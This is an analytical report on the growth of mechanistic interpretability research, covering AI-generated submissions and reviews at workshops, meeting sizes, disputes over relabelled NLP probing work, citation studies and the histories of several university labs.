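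The percentages depend on how the detector divides the text. With the usual stretches, 42.7% of the 2026 position papers scored at least 90%, compared with 12.7% when the stretches were about 100 words long. Shorter stretches locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. Comparisons between groups of papers scored with the same settings are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

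Pangram also measures only how a text reads. A paper written by hand would get a low score even if an agent did all the research, and a paper on careful experiments would get a high one if a chatbot wrote it, perhaps because the researchers' English was weak. The score doesn't show whether the authors understood their paper or whether its results are right.

Subject to those limits, the results show that AI-generated writing became more common from one edition of the workshop to the next. Solo papers, and papers by people who were first author on several, contained more of it than average. Over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights, the strongest submissions, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Rejected papers contained the most AI-generated writing, and heavily AI-generated papers were much less likely to be accepted.

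The scores and the chairs' experience suggest that AI-generated papers tend to be worse, but the scores alone can't prove it, because reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot. The link between AI writing and rejection without review is partly a result of how the chairs screened papers. Before reviewing began, they used Pangram to find heavily AI-generated abstracts and another program to find invented references, and one of the chairs then looked at each paper that either program had flagged. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions at this stage, and only when the abstract was incomprehensible or the fabrication egregious. AI writing was not enough in itself. The NeurIPS position track was stricter. It required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking this rule.

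The chairs asked the authors of high-scoring abstracts for permission to publish them as examples. Nearly all declined.

The detector classified almost all reviews as human-written in 2024. In 2026 it flagged at least one passage as AI-written in half of the reviews, and every passage in 17%. These figures are rough because a review often has only a few passages. Pangram's analysis of reviews for the main ICLR conference in 2026 had found a similar share of fully flagged reviews, 21%.

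AI-generated reviews of AI-generated papers were also more favourable, with an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 in human-written reviews. Since the two kinds of review might have covered different papers, the chairs also looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one of each. On the same paper, the AI-generated review was on average 1.38 points more favourable. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that AI-generated papers would have scored even higher if more reviewers had used AI to generate their reviews.

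### Explaining 2025 and 2026 separately

AI writing tools can explain only a small part of the rise from 143 submissions to 320, because few authors seem to have relied on AI for their text by the August 2025 deadline. In a sample of 996 papers submitted to the NeurIPS datasets track that year, 5.6% had at least half of their text flagged as AI-generated. Pangram found that 9% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in autumn 2025 were more than half AI-generated. At those rates, between 18 and 29 of the workshop's 320 submissions would have been mostly AI text, far fewer than the increase of 177.

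The position track had a much higher rate in 2025, at 28.5%. Even if the workshop had matched that rate and none of those papers would have existed without AI, about 230 submissions would remain, 60% more than in 2024. Position papers are also a poor comparison, because most people at the workshop report experiments.

Repeat submissions can't have mattered much in 2025 either, unless they were more common then than in 2026. That leaves growth in the number of researchers as the main cause of the rise up to 2025, though the larger host conference may have contributed. The attendance of over 600 also suggests that there were more researchers, since AI-written papers would not by themselves raise attendance. AI may still have contributed in ways that a text detector misses, such as by helping people write code for their experiments.

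In the same NeurIPS track, renamed by 2026, the share of papers with at least half of their text flagged rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in the year to 2026. If the workshop saw the same rise, about 350 of its 801 submissions were mostly AI text. The remaining 450 or so would be about one and a half times the equivalent number for 2025. That increase, over eight and a half months, is close to the yearly rate of growth before August 2025. On this estimate, the number of people writing their own papers kept growing at about its old pace, and AI-generated text accounts for the acceleration.

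The estimate depends heavily on the borrowed rate. With the position track's figures, which rose from 28.5% to 70.5%, papers written mostly by people would have grown by only about 3% between 2025 and 2026. Both versions also assume that no flagged paper would exist without AI, which is surely too harsh, since some authors would have written theirs anyway. Still, the jump to 801 is weak evidence that the field itself more than doubled in under a year. The earlier counts of 143 and 320 are much better evidence of the field's growth up to 2025.

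The chairs don't want to discourage the use of AI in research, and they think going back to working without it is unrealistic. They propose that workshops and conferences publish the authors' names for all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. People who repeatedly submitted careless papers would then get a reputation for it.

### Other meetings

A newcomer to the field had several other places to present work by 2025. The table gives the sizes of the main ones.

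| Meeting | Date | Submissions | Accepted or presented | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | 27 July 2024 | 143 | 93 | – |
| New England meeting (NEMI), Boston | 19 August 2024 | – | – | – |
| Actionable Interpretability, ICML | 19 July 2025 | about 160 (estimate) | 82 | – |
| New England meeting (NEMI), Boston | 22 August 2025 | – | 75 | – |
| BlackboxNLP, EMNLP | 9 November 2025 | 99 | 57 | – |
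| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, NeurIPS | 7 December 2025 | 320 | – | over 600 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML | July 2026 | 801 | – | – |
| New England meeting (NEMI), Boston | 14 August 2026 | over 100 | – | nearly 300 |

The older academic community in computational linguistics has run the BlackboxNLP workshop since 2018. The eighth edition, BlackboxNLP (2025) in Suzhou, China, accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and 3 papers from a shared task in which teams competed to locate circuits in language models. The workshop listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. The younger workshop, then in its second edition, still received more than three times as many submissions as BlackboxNLP that year.

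Tal Haklay, a PhD student at the Technion in Israel, described the meeting of 19 July 2025 as the first Actionable Interpretability Workshop, focused on turning insights into practical use. The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) listed 82 different posters, 20 of them online only. The posters' numbers run up to 160, which suggests about that many submissions. Some posters were on sparse autoencoders and probes, but others explained recommender systems or predictions about hospital patients, so the total is not a count of mechanistic interpretability posters. At NeurIPS that December, the CogInterp workshop, which applied ideas from cognitive science to the inner workings of neural networks, ran on the same day as the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Manifund's *the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision* is a funding proposal for a meeting at CVPR, a computer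 vision conference.

The New England meeting (NEMI) is independent of any conference. David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT were the senior organisers of the first one. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) particularly encouraged graduate students in the region to take part. They needed to send only an abstract of up to 500 words, which could describe unfinished or already published work. The programme for NEMI (2025) lists 75 posters. A year later, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), the meeting had over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, some from California, the UK and the Netherlands.

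The New England meeting must have had at least 75 submissions in 2025, so unless "over 100" means far more than 100, it grew much less than the international workshop, where submissions rose 2.5-fold. This fits the idea that AI-generated papers inflated the international figure, because a short abstract takes little time to write even without AI, and people mostly submit one only if they plan to attend. But a regional meeting also has fewer people to draw on, so the comparison is only suggestive.

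Adding up the meetings' totals would count some work twice, since authors can present the same work at more than one meeting. At least four posters from the Actionable Interpretability workshop appeared again at the New England meeting five weeks later, including one on what happens inside a model just before it writes "wait" and reconsiders its reasoning.

The chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop pointed out that two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200 submissions, roughly as many as ICLR had in 2022. This would take a little over a year at the rate of growth between the 2025 and 2026 deadlines. The chairs did not propose a dedicated conference, but one reader of their analysis suggested separate venues for AI safety research done with heavy use of AI, so that its authors could share it without adding to the load on reviewers elsewhere.

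## Older research under a new name: history, citations and a survey

Counts of papers or submissions don't distinguish new lines of research from old ones that researchers have given a fashionable name. Some researchers in computational linguistics have complained that newcomers kept rediscovering their results. If they are right, part of the growth between 2022 and 2025 was existing research under new names.

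### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both published in the older field before 2020, trace it to 2016. Around that time, some researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, began to look for grammar and other linguistic structure inside recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Many of them struggled to find an audience until transformers began to top NLP benchmarks and more people wanted to know how these models worked. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in 2018, was one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL added an "Interpretability and Analysis" track to its main conference.

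By then NLP researchers were already using most of the methods now associated with mechanistic interpretability. They trained probes on activations. They looked for single neurons that tracked sentiment, syntax or bias, and often checked the results with interventions. In 2019 several groups reported attention heads that followed the syntax of a sentence. NLP researchers had also argued at length over whether such findings revealed causes or only correlations.

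Mechanistic interpretability started in computer vision, where saliency maps were the norm, so tracing circuits through a network was a departure. Computer vision and NLP also had little contact. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 referred to CVPR, the computer vision conference, as to any of the ACL conferences. When the researchers behind the Circuits thread turned to language in 2021, other people in that area were already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the result a historical accident. Popular guides for beginners prolonged it, because many start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

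The two groups clashed in 2023, when the newcomers began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, wrote on social media that a paper on reading and controlling models' representations had ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others said that particular results were not new.

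Activation patching was also credited to the wrong people. Nanda's guide traced it to the 2022 ROME paper, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Stephen Casper made a similar complaint from inside the AI safety community in a 2023 post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*. Casper had often heard people there advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. Casper had also recently co-written a survey of research on the insides of neural networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on work from the safety community.

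Casper's most detailed example is the vocabulary of polysemantic neurons and "superposition", Olah and colleagues' term for packing many features into fewer neurons. Machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and a 2016 paper on word representations had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". Casper thought the new terms had cut two groups of researchers off from each other.

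Readers of the post disagreed about how serious this was. One thought that causal scrubbing, a method from safety researchers for testing explanations of a network, probably duplicated work on "causal abstraction" by Geiger, Icard and Potts. Another objected to Casper's claim that mechanistic interpretability resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. This reader agreed that the two fields had something to learn from each other but thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word. A third argued that reframing old ideas can be valuable.

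### Why the name spread

Despite the complaints, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe give mostly practical reasons. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Students wanted to work on it too. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, noted that it was the topic that most excited incoming PhD students. At many elite universities, student societies discussed it and existential risk over free meals.

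A professor who had trained probes since 2017 could therefore attract students and money by changing only the description of a project. A more innocent reason to adopt the new vocabulary was that the newcomers read and cited papers that used it, so an NLP researcher who wanted to take part in their discussions had to use it too.

The newcomers did bring new questions and methods, which is the best reply to the charge of relabelling. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise critical, say so. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, while the research on induction heads explained how two heads in different layers work together. This excited the older community, and some of its members began searching for circuits. The newcomers were also particularly interested in how abilities form during training, though NLP researchers had studied that too.

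Anthropic's 2023 results on sparse autoencoders set off a rush of follow-up papers, but NLP researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since 2018.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka retell the dispute and report the newcomers' defence that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. They think the argument did both sides good, because it pushed them to re-examine and combine their methods. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's own review also applies the label to older work. Its chapter on the current state of mechanistic interpretability includes a method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, the year before the label existed, which uses probes to recover a sentence's syntax tree from a model's activations.

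### Finding the neurons for French

Probing for single neurons is a good example of how old and new work overlap. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model registers that a text is in French. The researcher runs many French and non-French passages through the model and records the activations of one layer, h₁ to h_d. A linear probe then learns a weight for each of these d neurons and computes a score:

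score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

A positive score from the probe means "French". A probe that classifies new passages correctly may have combined weak evidence from thousands of neurons, so its accuracy does not show which neurons matter.

NLP researchers had worked on this problem for years. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) lists several solutions. From 2019 on, some groups trained a classifier on all the neurons and used it to find the neurons most important for a concept. In 2020, another group fitted a single statistical model to a whole layer and used it to derive a separate probe for each neuron.

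Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who came to the problem from mechanistic interpretability, proposed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). A sparse probe has at most k nonzero weights, so with k = 1 it uses a single neuron. If that neuron detects French text almost as well as the whole layer does, the model has something close to a dedicated French neuron. If the score keeps improving as k rises, the information is spread across several neurons. Choosing the best k neurons out of thousands is hard, so the team retrained the probe repeatedly with fewer neurons each time, and for small k used an exact optimisation method.

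A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), summarises what Gurnee and colleagues found. In the middle layers, some individual neurons detected contexts such as French text or program code, and the researchers used ablations to test how much these neurons contributed to the model's behaviour. For compound words, a neuron could distinguish a compound from other word pairs that shared one of its parts, but it also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three individually ambiguous neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations. This is what one would expect if the model stores features in superposition, though Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that it had more features than neurons.

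Gurnee and colleagues used an established kind of probe for an established aim, finding the neurons behind a concept. What was new was the strict limit on k, the number of neurons the probe could use, and the use of the probe to look for superposition in a trained language model. They cited the earlier probing studies, placed their method among them and presented it as a partial remedy for known weaknesses of single-neuron probing. Bereska and Gavves see no clear-cut line between probing in mechanistic interpretability and probing elsewhere, only a nuanced difference in goals. Anyone counting papers still has to draw a line, and could reasonably put this paper on either side.

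### The size and standing of the older field

The older field was also growing under its own name. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers in the interpretability and analysis tracks of ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023, a rise of 78% and the fastest growth of any track that existed throughout those years. Part of the rise may come from a change of label, because the 2023 count includes a new EMNLP track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", which could have drawn papers that had little to do with interpretability.

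Their category is far wider than mechanistic interpretability, covering any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave or work inside, including studies of bias, robustness and training. Even so, there was a lot of existing work to relabel. In 2023, these two conferences accepted 160 such papers, while only 13 papers at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban searched had "mechanistic interpretability" as a keyword.

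Mosbach and colleagues tested a common criticism, that interpretability research has little influence on the rest of NLP. They started with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023 and used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to add the works these papers cited and the works that cited them. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

Average citation counts are a poor way to compare fields, because a few famous papers can dominate them. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another group published in the same year. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 40 citations and three translation papers have 1, 4 and 6. The interpretability paper has more citations in six of the nine possible pairs, so the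 index is 67%. It would still be 67% if the most cited paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40.

In 2023 the real index for interpretability and analysis against machine translation was 57.1%, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

They also measured betweenness centrality, which indicates how often a paper connects others. A paper's centrality is the share of the shortest citation chains, over all pairs of papers, that pass through it. The median for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, which is tiny because the graph has so many pairs. Only the track on large language models had a higher median, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Centrality was only loosely correlated with the number of citations (0.33), so it adds some information beyond citation counts. Interpretability papers seem to link parts of NLP that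 otherwise have less to do with each other.

Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the field. Mosbach and colleagues had to use a classifier to guess the topics of papers outside ACL and EMNLP. On 556 papers that they labelled by hand, the classifier was never wrong when it marked a paper as interpretability, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers. Every citation from a paper it missed would count as coming from outside the field, overstating the field's influence on other research. They avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with only the conferences' own track labels. In that analysis, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37%) came from other interpretability papers, and the remaining 63% came from elsewhere.

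The share of references that went to interpretability ranged from 1.3% in papers on sentiment analysis to 11.2% in papers on large language models. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the field, 22 drew heavily on some interpretability work, by Semantic Scholar's measure.

### What 138 researchers thought

In spring 2024 Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in NLP, of whom 61% did not work on interpretability and 41% were PhD students. All but five considered interpretability research important. Of those who worked on it, 91% said it gave them ideas for their own research, compared with 60% of those who did not.

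Respondents mostly agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability and analysis, but most did not agree that it would have been impossible. Those who worked in the field, those who read a lot of its research and those who often used its concepts each rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did.

Insiders may simply have known the field better, or, as Mosbach and colleagues suggest, they may have judged it by its average paper while outsiders knew only the few famous ones. People who answered may also have been friendlier to the field than those who ignored the survey. Only five respondents were full professors.

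When asked what the field lacked, a quarter of those who answered said a bigger picture or a more unified understanding, and one in ten said agreement on which methods to trust.

Mosbach and colleagues asked respondents to name papers that had influenced their work, and 29 papers were named more than once. Only five of these (17%) were about mechanistic interpretability, compared with seven about probing and ten about the analysis of representations. The good results for citations and centrality therefore mainly reflect the older, wider field. They can't show whether the newer work was equally influential, particularly since the study excluded papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR unless they cited or were cited by the NLP papers, and did not systematically cover blog posts.

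### Whether the communities now cite each other

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of citations between the two communities. The graph that Mosbach and colleagues built doesn't separate them, because both kinds of paper fall under the same track. The evidence that the communities have moved closer is therefore limited to individual signs.

As early as 2023, citations went in both directions. Gurnee and colleagues cited the NLP literature on probing, and *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* cited mechanistic interpretability work by Elhage and colleagues. That year, Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to ACL and BlackboxNLP, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide. Nanda conceded that these researchers had been engaging with general machine learning conferences but not with specialised NLP ones. Some had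 been put off by ACL's preprint rules, which ACL has since relaxed.

By January 2025, researchers from both sides were writing together. Sharkey and colleagues' review of the field's open problems has co-authors from Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and other companies and nonprofits. Its other co-authors include Casper, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, who also co-wrote the study by Mosbach and colleagues, and Atticus Geiger, whose work on causal abstraction the safety community had seemed to overlook two years before. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues credit probes, attribution methods and concept-based approaches to the wider NLP and representation learning communities, and say these methods can sometimes replace a mechanistic analysis.

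Review papers are the most likely to acknowledge older research, because they are meant to cover a whole literature. An ordinary conference paper by a new PhD student could still cite nothing published before 2021.

### How much of the growth relabelling could explain

One way to test for relabelling is to sort papers by method rather than by what their authors call them. Calderon and Reichart did something close to this in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, using a language model to assign papers on interpreting language systems to a set of approaches. A paper counted as mechanistic if it explained what internal components such as neurons, attention heads or circuits do, so a neuron study from 2018 could qualify even though nobody used the term then.

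Of 1,495 NLP papers from 2015 to mid-2024, 167 were mechanistic by this test and 168 used probing, or about 11% each. Calderon and Reichart say the shares of most approaches were generally stable over the decade. In the last two years, mechanistic work made up 10.6% of the papers that didn't involve large language models and 15.2% of those that did, so its overall share can't have risen much above the long-run 11%.

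The total number of papers on interpreting language systems roughly doubled after large language models arrived, and the share about models' internal components stayed stable. Research on those components therefore grew at about the same pace as the rest of interpretability. The keyword count doubled in only one year, from 2023 to 2024. The label spread faster than the methods it describes, as would be expected if existing research were being relabelled.

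The comparison has weaknesses. The language model processed only titles and abstracts, so an author's choice of words could still have affected its output. The data also stop in mid-2024, before the largest jump in the keyword count.

For the later period, data from Moshkovitz and colleagues can be used to set a rough upper limit on how much of the growth came from renaming. They recorded which explainability papers at three conferences claimed to be mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Renaming work would raise the mechanistic share of explainability papers without adding to the total. The table compares the estimated number of mechanistic papers in the later year with the number there would have been if their share had stayed the same.

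| Conference | Earlier year | Later year at the same share | Later year, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 18 | 32 | 49 |
| Total | 41 | 60 | 92 |

Mechanistic papers increased by 51. About 19 of these, or nearly two fifths, would have appeared anyway because explainability papers of every kind increased. The other 32 came from mechanistic papers' rising share of explainability research, so relabelling could explain at most about three fifths of the growth. It probably explains less, since some authors must really have switched to circuits or sparse autoencoders.

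The limit could be too low because Moshkovitz and colleagues found papers by searching abstracts for words such as "interpretability". If researchers used to call their work "analysis", it would enter the data only after they renamed it, and would then look like an addition to the field.

Two other facts suggest that relabelling by the NLP community was not the main cause. The 2025 papers with the keyword probably all came from the three general machine learning conferences. If so, NLP researchers who adopted the label at ACL added nothing to the rise to 100 papers, though those who published at those conferences could have. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also received 177 more submissions in 2025 than in 2024, while BlackboxNLP received 99 in total. Even if everyone who submitted to BlackboxNLP had sent the same paper to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, this would explain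 little more than half of the increase.

To settle the question, someone would have to delete the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" from all the papers published at the main machine learning and NLP conferences since about 2018, then have readers record the methods in each. The authors' publication records would also help show whether the field had mainly changed its name, with most people who used the label in 2025 having published on model internals before 2022, or had mainly drawn in researchers who had published nothing on the subject by then. Calderon and Reichart have released their labelled papers, and Mosbach and colleagues have released their citation graph. Both would need extending to 2025, and the graph would also need full lists of papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

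## How university labs took it up

What members did before they joined would show whether the field grew by drawing in new people or by renaming work that researchers were already doing. Nobody appears to have published a census of university labs in the field, but the histories of five well-known professors offer some evidence. They came to mechanistic interpretability from computer vision, computational linguistics, physics and data visualisation, and for different reasons. They are not a typical sample, because labs with famous papers, large grants and good websites are much easier to trace than a professor with one interested student and two workshop papers.

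### A new lab at Northeastern

David Bau worked as a software engineer for about two decades, mostly at Microsoft and Google, before starting a PhD in a computer vision lab at MIT in 2015. Bau's first relevant paper, *Network Dissection*, appeared at CVPR in 2017, three years before the Circuits thread. It introduced a way to measure how closely single units in an image classifier match concepts that people have words for. After a year as a postdoc at Harvard, Bau became an assistant professor at Northeastern University in Boston in 2022.

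The new lab focused solely on interpretability from the start. In *Information for Students*, Bau invited PhD students and postdocs to help build "a leading research lab for interpretable neural networks". ROME, the method for editing facts stored in a language model, appeared at NeurIPS that same year, with an undergraduate, Kevin Meng, as first author.

By 2026 Bau listed 11 PhD students and seven postdocs, including three postdocs who had left and one who had yet to arrive. Bau had two papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined in 2022, three in 2023, four in 2024 and seven in 2025, excluding special tracks for position papers and creative work. Only one of the seven from 2025 has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, and two are about image generators.

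Bau's stated motive was at first scientific curiosity. In a video about the dissertation research, Bau describes the chance to look at everything inside an artificial network as a way into "the grand and fundamental research problem of understanding how cognition works". On its website, the lab adds that anticipating and controlling these systems has become more urgent as they have grown more powerful. Bau was also in touch with people worried about AI risk early on. In March 2023 Bau told an AI safety retreat for MIT and Harvard that the country needed shared infrastructure for studying large models, and a year later began directing the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded project to build it.

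### Two routes from language research

Yonatan Belinkov, who complained in 2023 that newcomers were ignoring older work, had done some of that work himself. According to the Technion, his PhD thesis at MIT analysed how deep learning models represent language internally, with applications to translation and speech recognition. Belinkov lists two papers from 2017 on these subjects, including one on what translation models learn about the forms of words.

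In 2020 he co-wrote a NeurIPS paper that traced gender bias in language models with causal mediation analysis. In this method, researchers change the input, for instance by swapping a gendered word, and measure how much of the resulting change in output passes through a particular neuron or attention head. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later called a very similar method activation patching.

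Belinkov joined the Technion in October 2020 and co-authored ROME two years later. By 2025 his group was describing its published work as mechanistic interpretability. Haklay, one of his PhD students, presented a benchmark for the field at ICML that July and had a paper on finding circuits accepted for a talk at ACL. The group had moved from probes and bias towards circuits, but it had always studied model internals, so it probably shouldn't be counted as a new lab.

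Belinkov and Bau jointly won an early grant from Open Philanthropy, an AI safety funder with roots in effective altruism, for an "Initiative for the Interpretable Control of AI". In Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023), Belinkov said he wanted to trace the knowledge inside language models and find ways to control unexpected abilities, including harmful ones. In Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), he put more emphasis on engineering, saying the goal was to make models "more robust, efficient, and reliable", for example by detecting false answers in advance.

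Bau and Belinkov were among at least 24 researchers who shared $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022 for work relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists six of them under interpretability. The other four were Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. This was well before papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" became common. Bau and Belinkov already studied model internals, so the grant did not introduce them to the subject, though it may have made their groups larger or steered them towards safety.

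Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University came to the field less directly. She studied bioinformatics and worked in cybersecurity before doing a PhD in computer science. A biography from that period, Underline's *Mor Geva*, describes her research as building systems that can reason over text "in a robust and interpretable manner", which is a different aim from explaining existing systems. But one of her papers from those years, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, first posted in December 2020, became standard reading in mechanistic interpretability. Feed-forward layers are the parts of a transformer, between the attention layers, that process each position in the text separately. Geva and colleagues proposed that they work like a memory, in which some weights (the keys) respond to a pattern in the text and others (the values) then push the model towards words that tend to follow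 it.

Geva joined the faculty at Tel Aviv University after postdoctoral work at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI. She now focuses on the inner workings of large language models, according to the university's *Dr. Mor Geva*. She gives the pleasure of solving mysteries as her first motive and control over the models as her second. In *How AI language models 'think'*, she calls these models the most difficult puzzle she has studied and compares the work to deciphering DNA or tracing a cyberattack. Her lab has developed a way to delete specific knowledge from a model with little effect on its other abilities, which could be used to stop it from discussing certain topics.

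### Physics at MIT and visualisation at Harvard

Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Of the five professors, he gives the plainest safety motive. In *Max Tegmark*, an early 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he had moved his research from physics to machine learning almost five years before. He said his colleagues were polite at first but wondered whether he had lost his mind. They stopped asking what the point was after he and others won over more of the department and secured a $20 million National Science Foundation centre for AI and physics.

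His group's early method came from physics too. In a project called AI Feynman, the researchers used each of 100 equations from a famous series of physics lectures to generate a table of numbers. They trained a neural network to predict the last column from the others. They then fed the trained network new inputs to look for simplifying properties of the unknown formula, which often let them break it into smaller pieces and solve those one at a time. They recovered all 100 equations. They wanted to replace the network with something equally accurate that people could read, rather than describe how it computed its answers, as someone tracing a circuit would.

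This approach suits Tegmark's reason for doing the work. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he wrote that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove that it was. The Tegmark AI Safety Group says its main focus is mechanistic interpretability. Its three aims, in increasing order of ambition, are to diagnose, improve and guarantee the trustworthiness of AI systems. To guarantee trustworthiness, its members hope to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in a form that they can formally verify.

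An undated list of members names Tegmark, four PhD students and one master's student, so the group was much smaller than Bau's lab. Two of its papers on "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, were spotlights at ICLR in 2023. In another early paper, the researchers gave each neuron a position in space and used training that favoured short connections. The network separated into modules, which were easier to interpret. ML Anthology's page *Tegmark, Max* lists papers by the group at all three main machine learning conferences in 2025.

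Tegmark's students could also write openly about safety. Two of their MIT theses name it in their titles, Lad's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024) and Kantamneni's *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*. These students' experience may not have been typical, because few other supervisors combined tenure, a reputation made in another field and an institute of their own.

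Martin Wattenberg came from data visualisation. According to the Berkman Klein Center, he led a visualisation laboratory at IBM with Fernanda Viégas, founded a studio with her, and worked at Google on charts and graphics for products such as Search and YouTube before turning to machine learning. The November 2020 announcement that the two were joining Harvard's faculty, which is still on Harvard SEAS's *Martin Wattenberg* page, called them "trailblazing visualization experts" and did not mention interpretability in its headline.

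Their lab became known for work on the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues, including Wattenberg, Viégas and Bau, trained a network only on sequences of moves and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. They presented the result in a talk at ICLR in 2023. Wattenberg also contributed to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*.

According to Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organisation, a fund for reducing long-term risks gave Wattenberg and Viégas $110,000, mostly for a computing cluster and for hiring graduate students or postdocs. The two hoped eventually to build a dashboard that displays what an AI system believes about its user and about itself. Such a project would naturally interest visualisation researchers, and the fund wanted it because the dashboard might help developers notice deception. The fund could therefore support the work for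 safety reasons even if the Harvard researchers pursued it for engineering ones.

The five histories overlap a good deal. Bau spent a year as a postdoc in Wattenberg's lab. Belinkov, Bau, Wattenberg and Meng co-wrote an ICLR paper in 2024, and Belinkov spent the academic year 2025–26 at Harvard. At the first New England meeting, NEMI (2024), Tegmark gave the welcome, Wattenberg gave the opening keynote, Bau's student Koyena Pal gave an overview of the programme, and Bau closed the day. Much of what the histories document is therefore one network of people in Boston with close ties to Israel, rather than five universities discovering the same topic separately. The topic may have reached other places quite differently.

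### Students and their supervisors

There are hints that some students persuaded their supervisors to take up mechanistic interpretability, which would fit Sasha Rush's remark that no topic excited incoming PhD students more. This kind of influence is harder to trace than an appointment or a grant.

Student societies for AI safety sought out professors. Between January 2023 and November 2025, Bau spoke at least six times to safety groups at Harvard and MIT or at their retreats. He was already working on interpretability by then, but the students gave him, a professor at a neighbouring university, an audience that cared about risk.

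Doctoral committees also hint at how labs took up the field. Bau has served on 12 of them, seven at other universities: Brown, Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh, Harvard, MIT, Oxford and York in Canada. Serving on a committee lets him advise a PhD student whose supervisor works on something else. One of the seven was for Fazl Barez, a student of Shay Cohen, who works on language at Edinburgh. Barez went on to lead the large survey of November 2026, on which Cohen was a senior adviser. This sequence is consistent with Barez having drawn Cohen into the field, but also with Cohen having suggested the topic to him.

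### Courses

Teaching came somewhat later than research. In November 2023, Bau gave a guest lecture on interpretability and model editing in a Berkeley course on understanding large language models. The following spring, the LaCoCo Lab (2024) ran a seminar on probing language models in which students presented pairs of papers. That autumn, ITU Copenhagen's *Advanced Machine Learning* (2024), a general master's course, included one lecture on mechanistic interpretability, which covered circuit analysis and neurons with several meanings.

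Around the same time, Ostermann and Skachkova started a full course on the subject in Germany. They taught the seminar, *Recent Advances in Mechanistic Interpretability*, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, mainly for master's students, and repeated it in 2025. They introduced the topic as a subfield of explainable AI. The reading list was mostly conference papers, but it also included recent work that had earned its authors little formal credit: a LessWrong post and two of Anthropic's web articles on sparse autoencoders.

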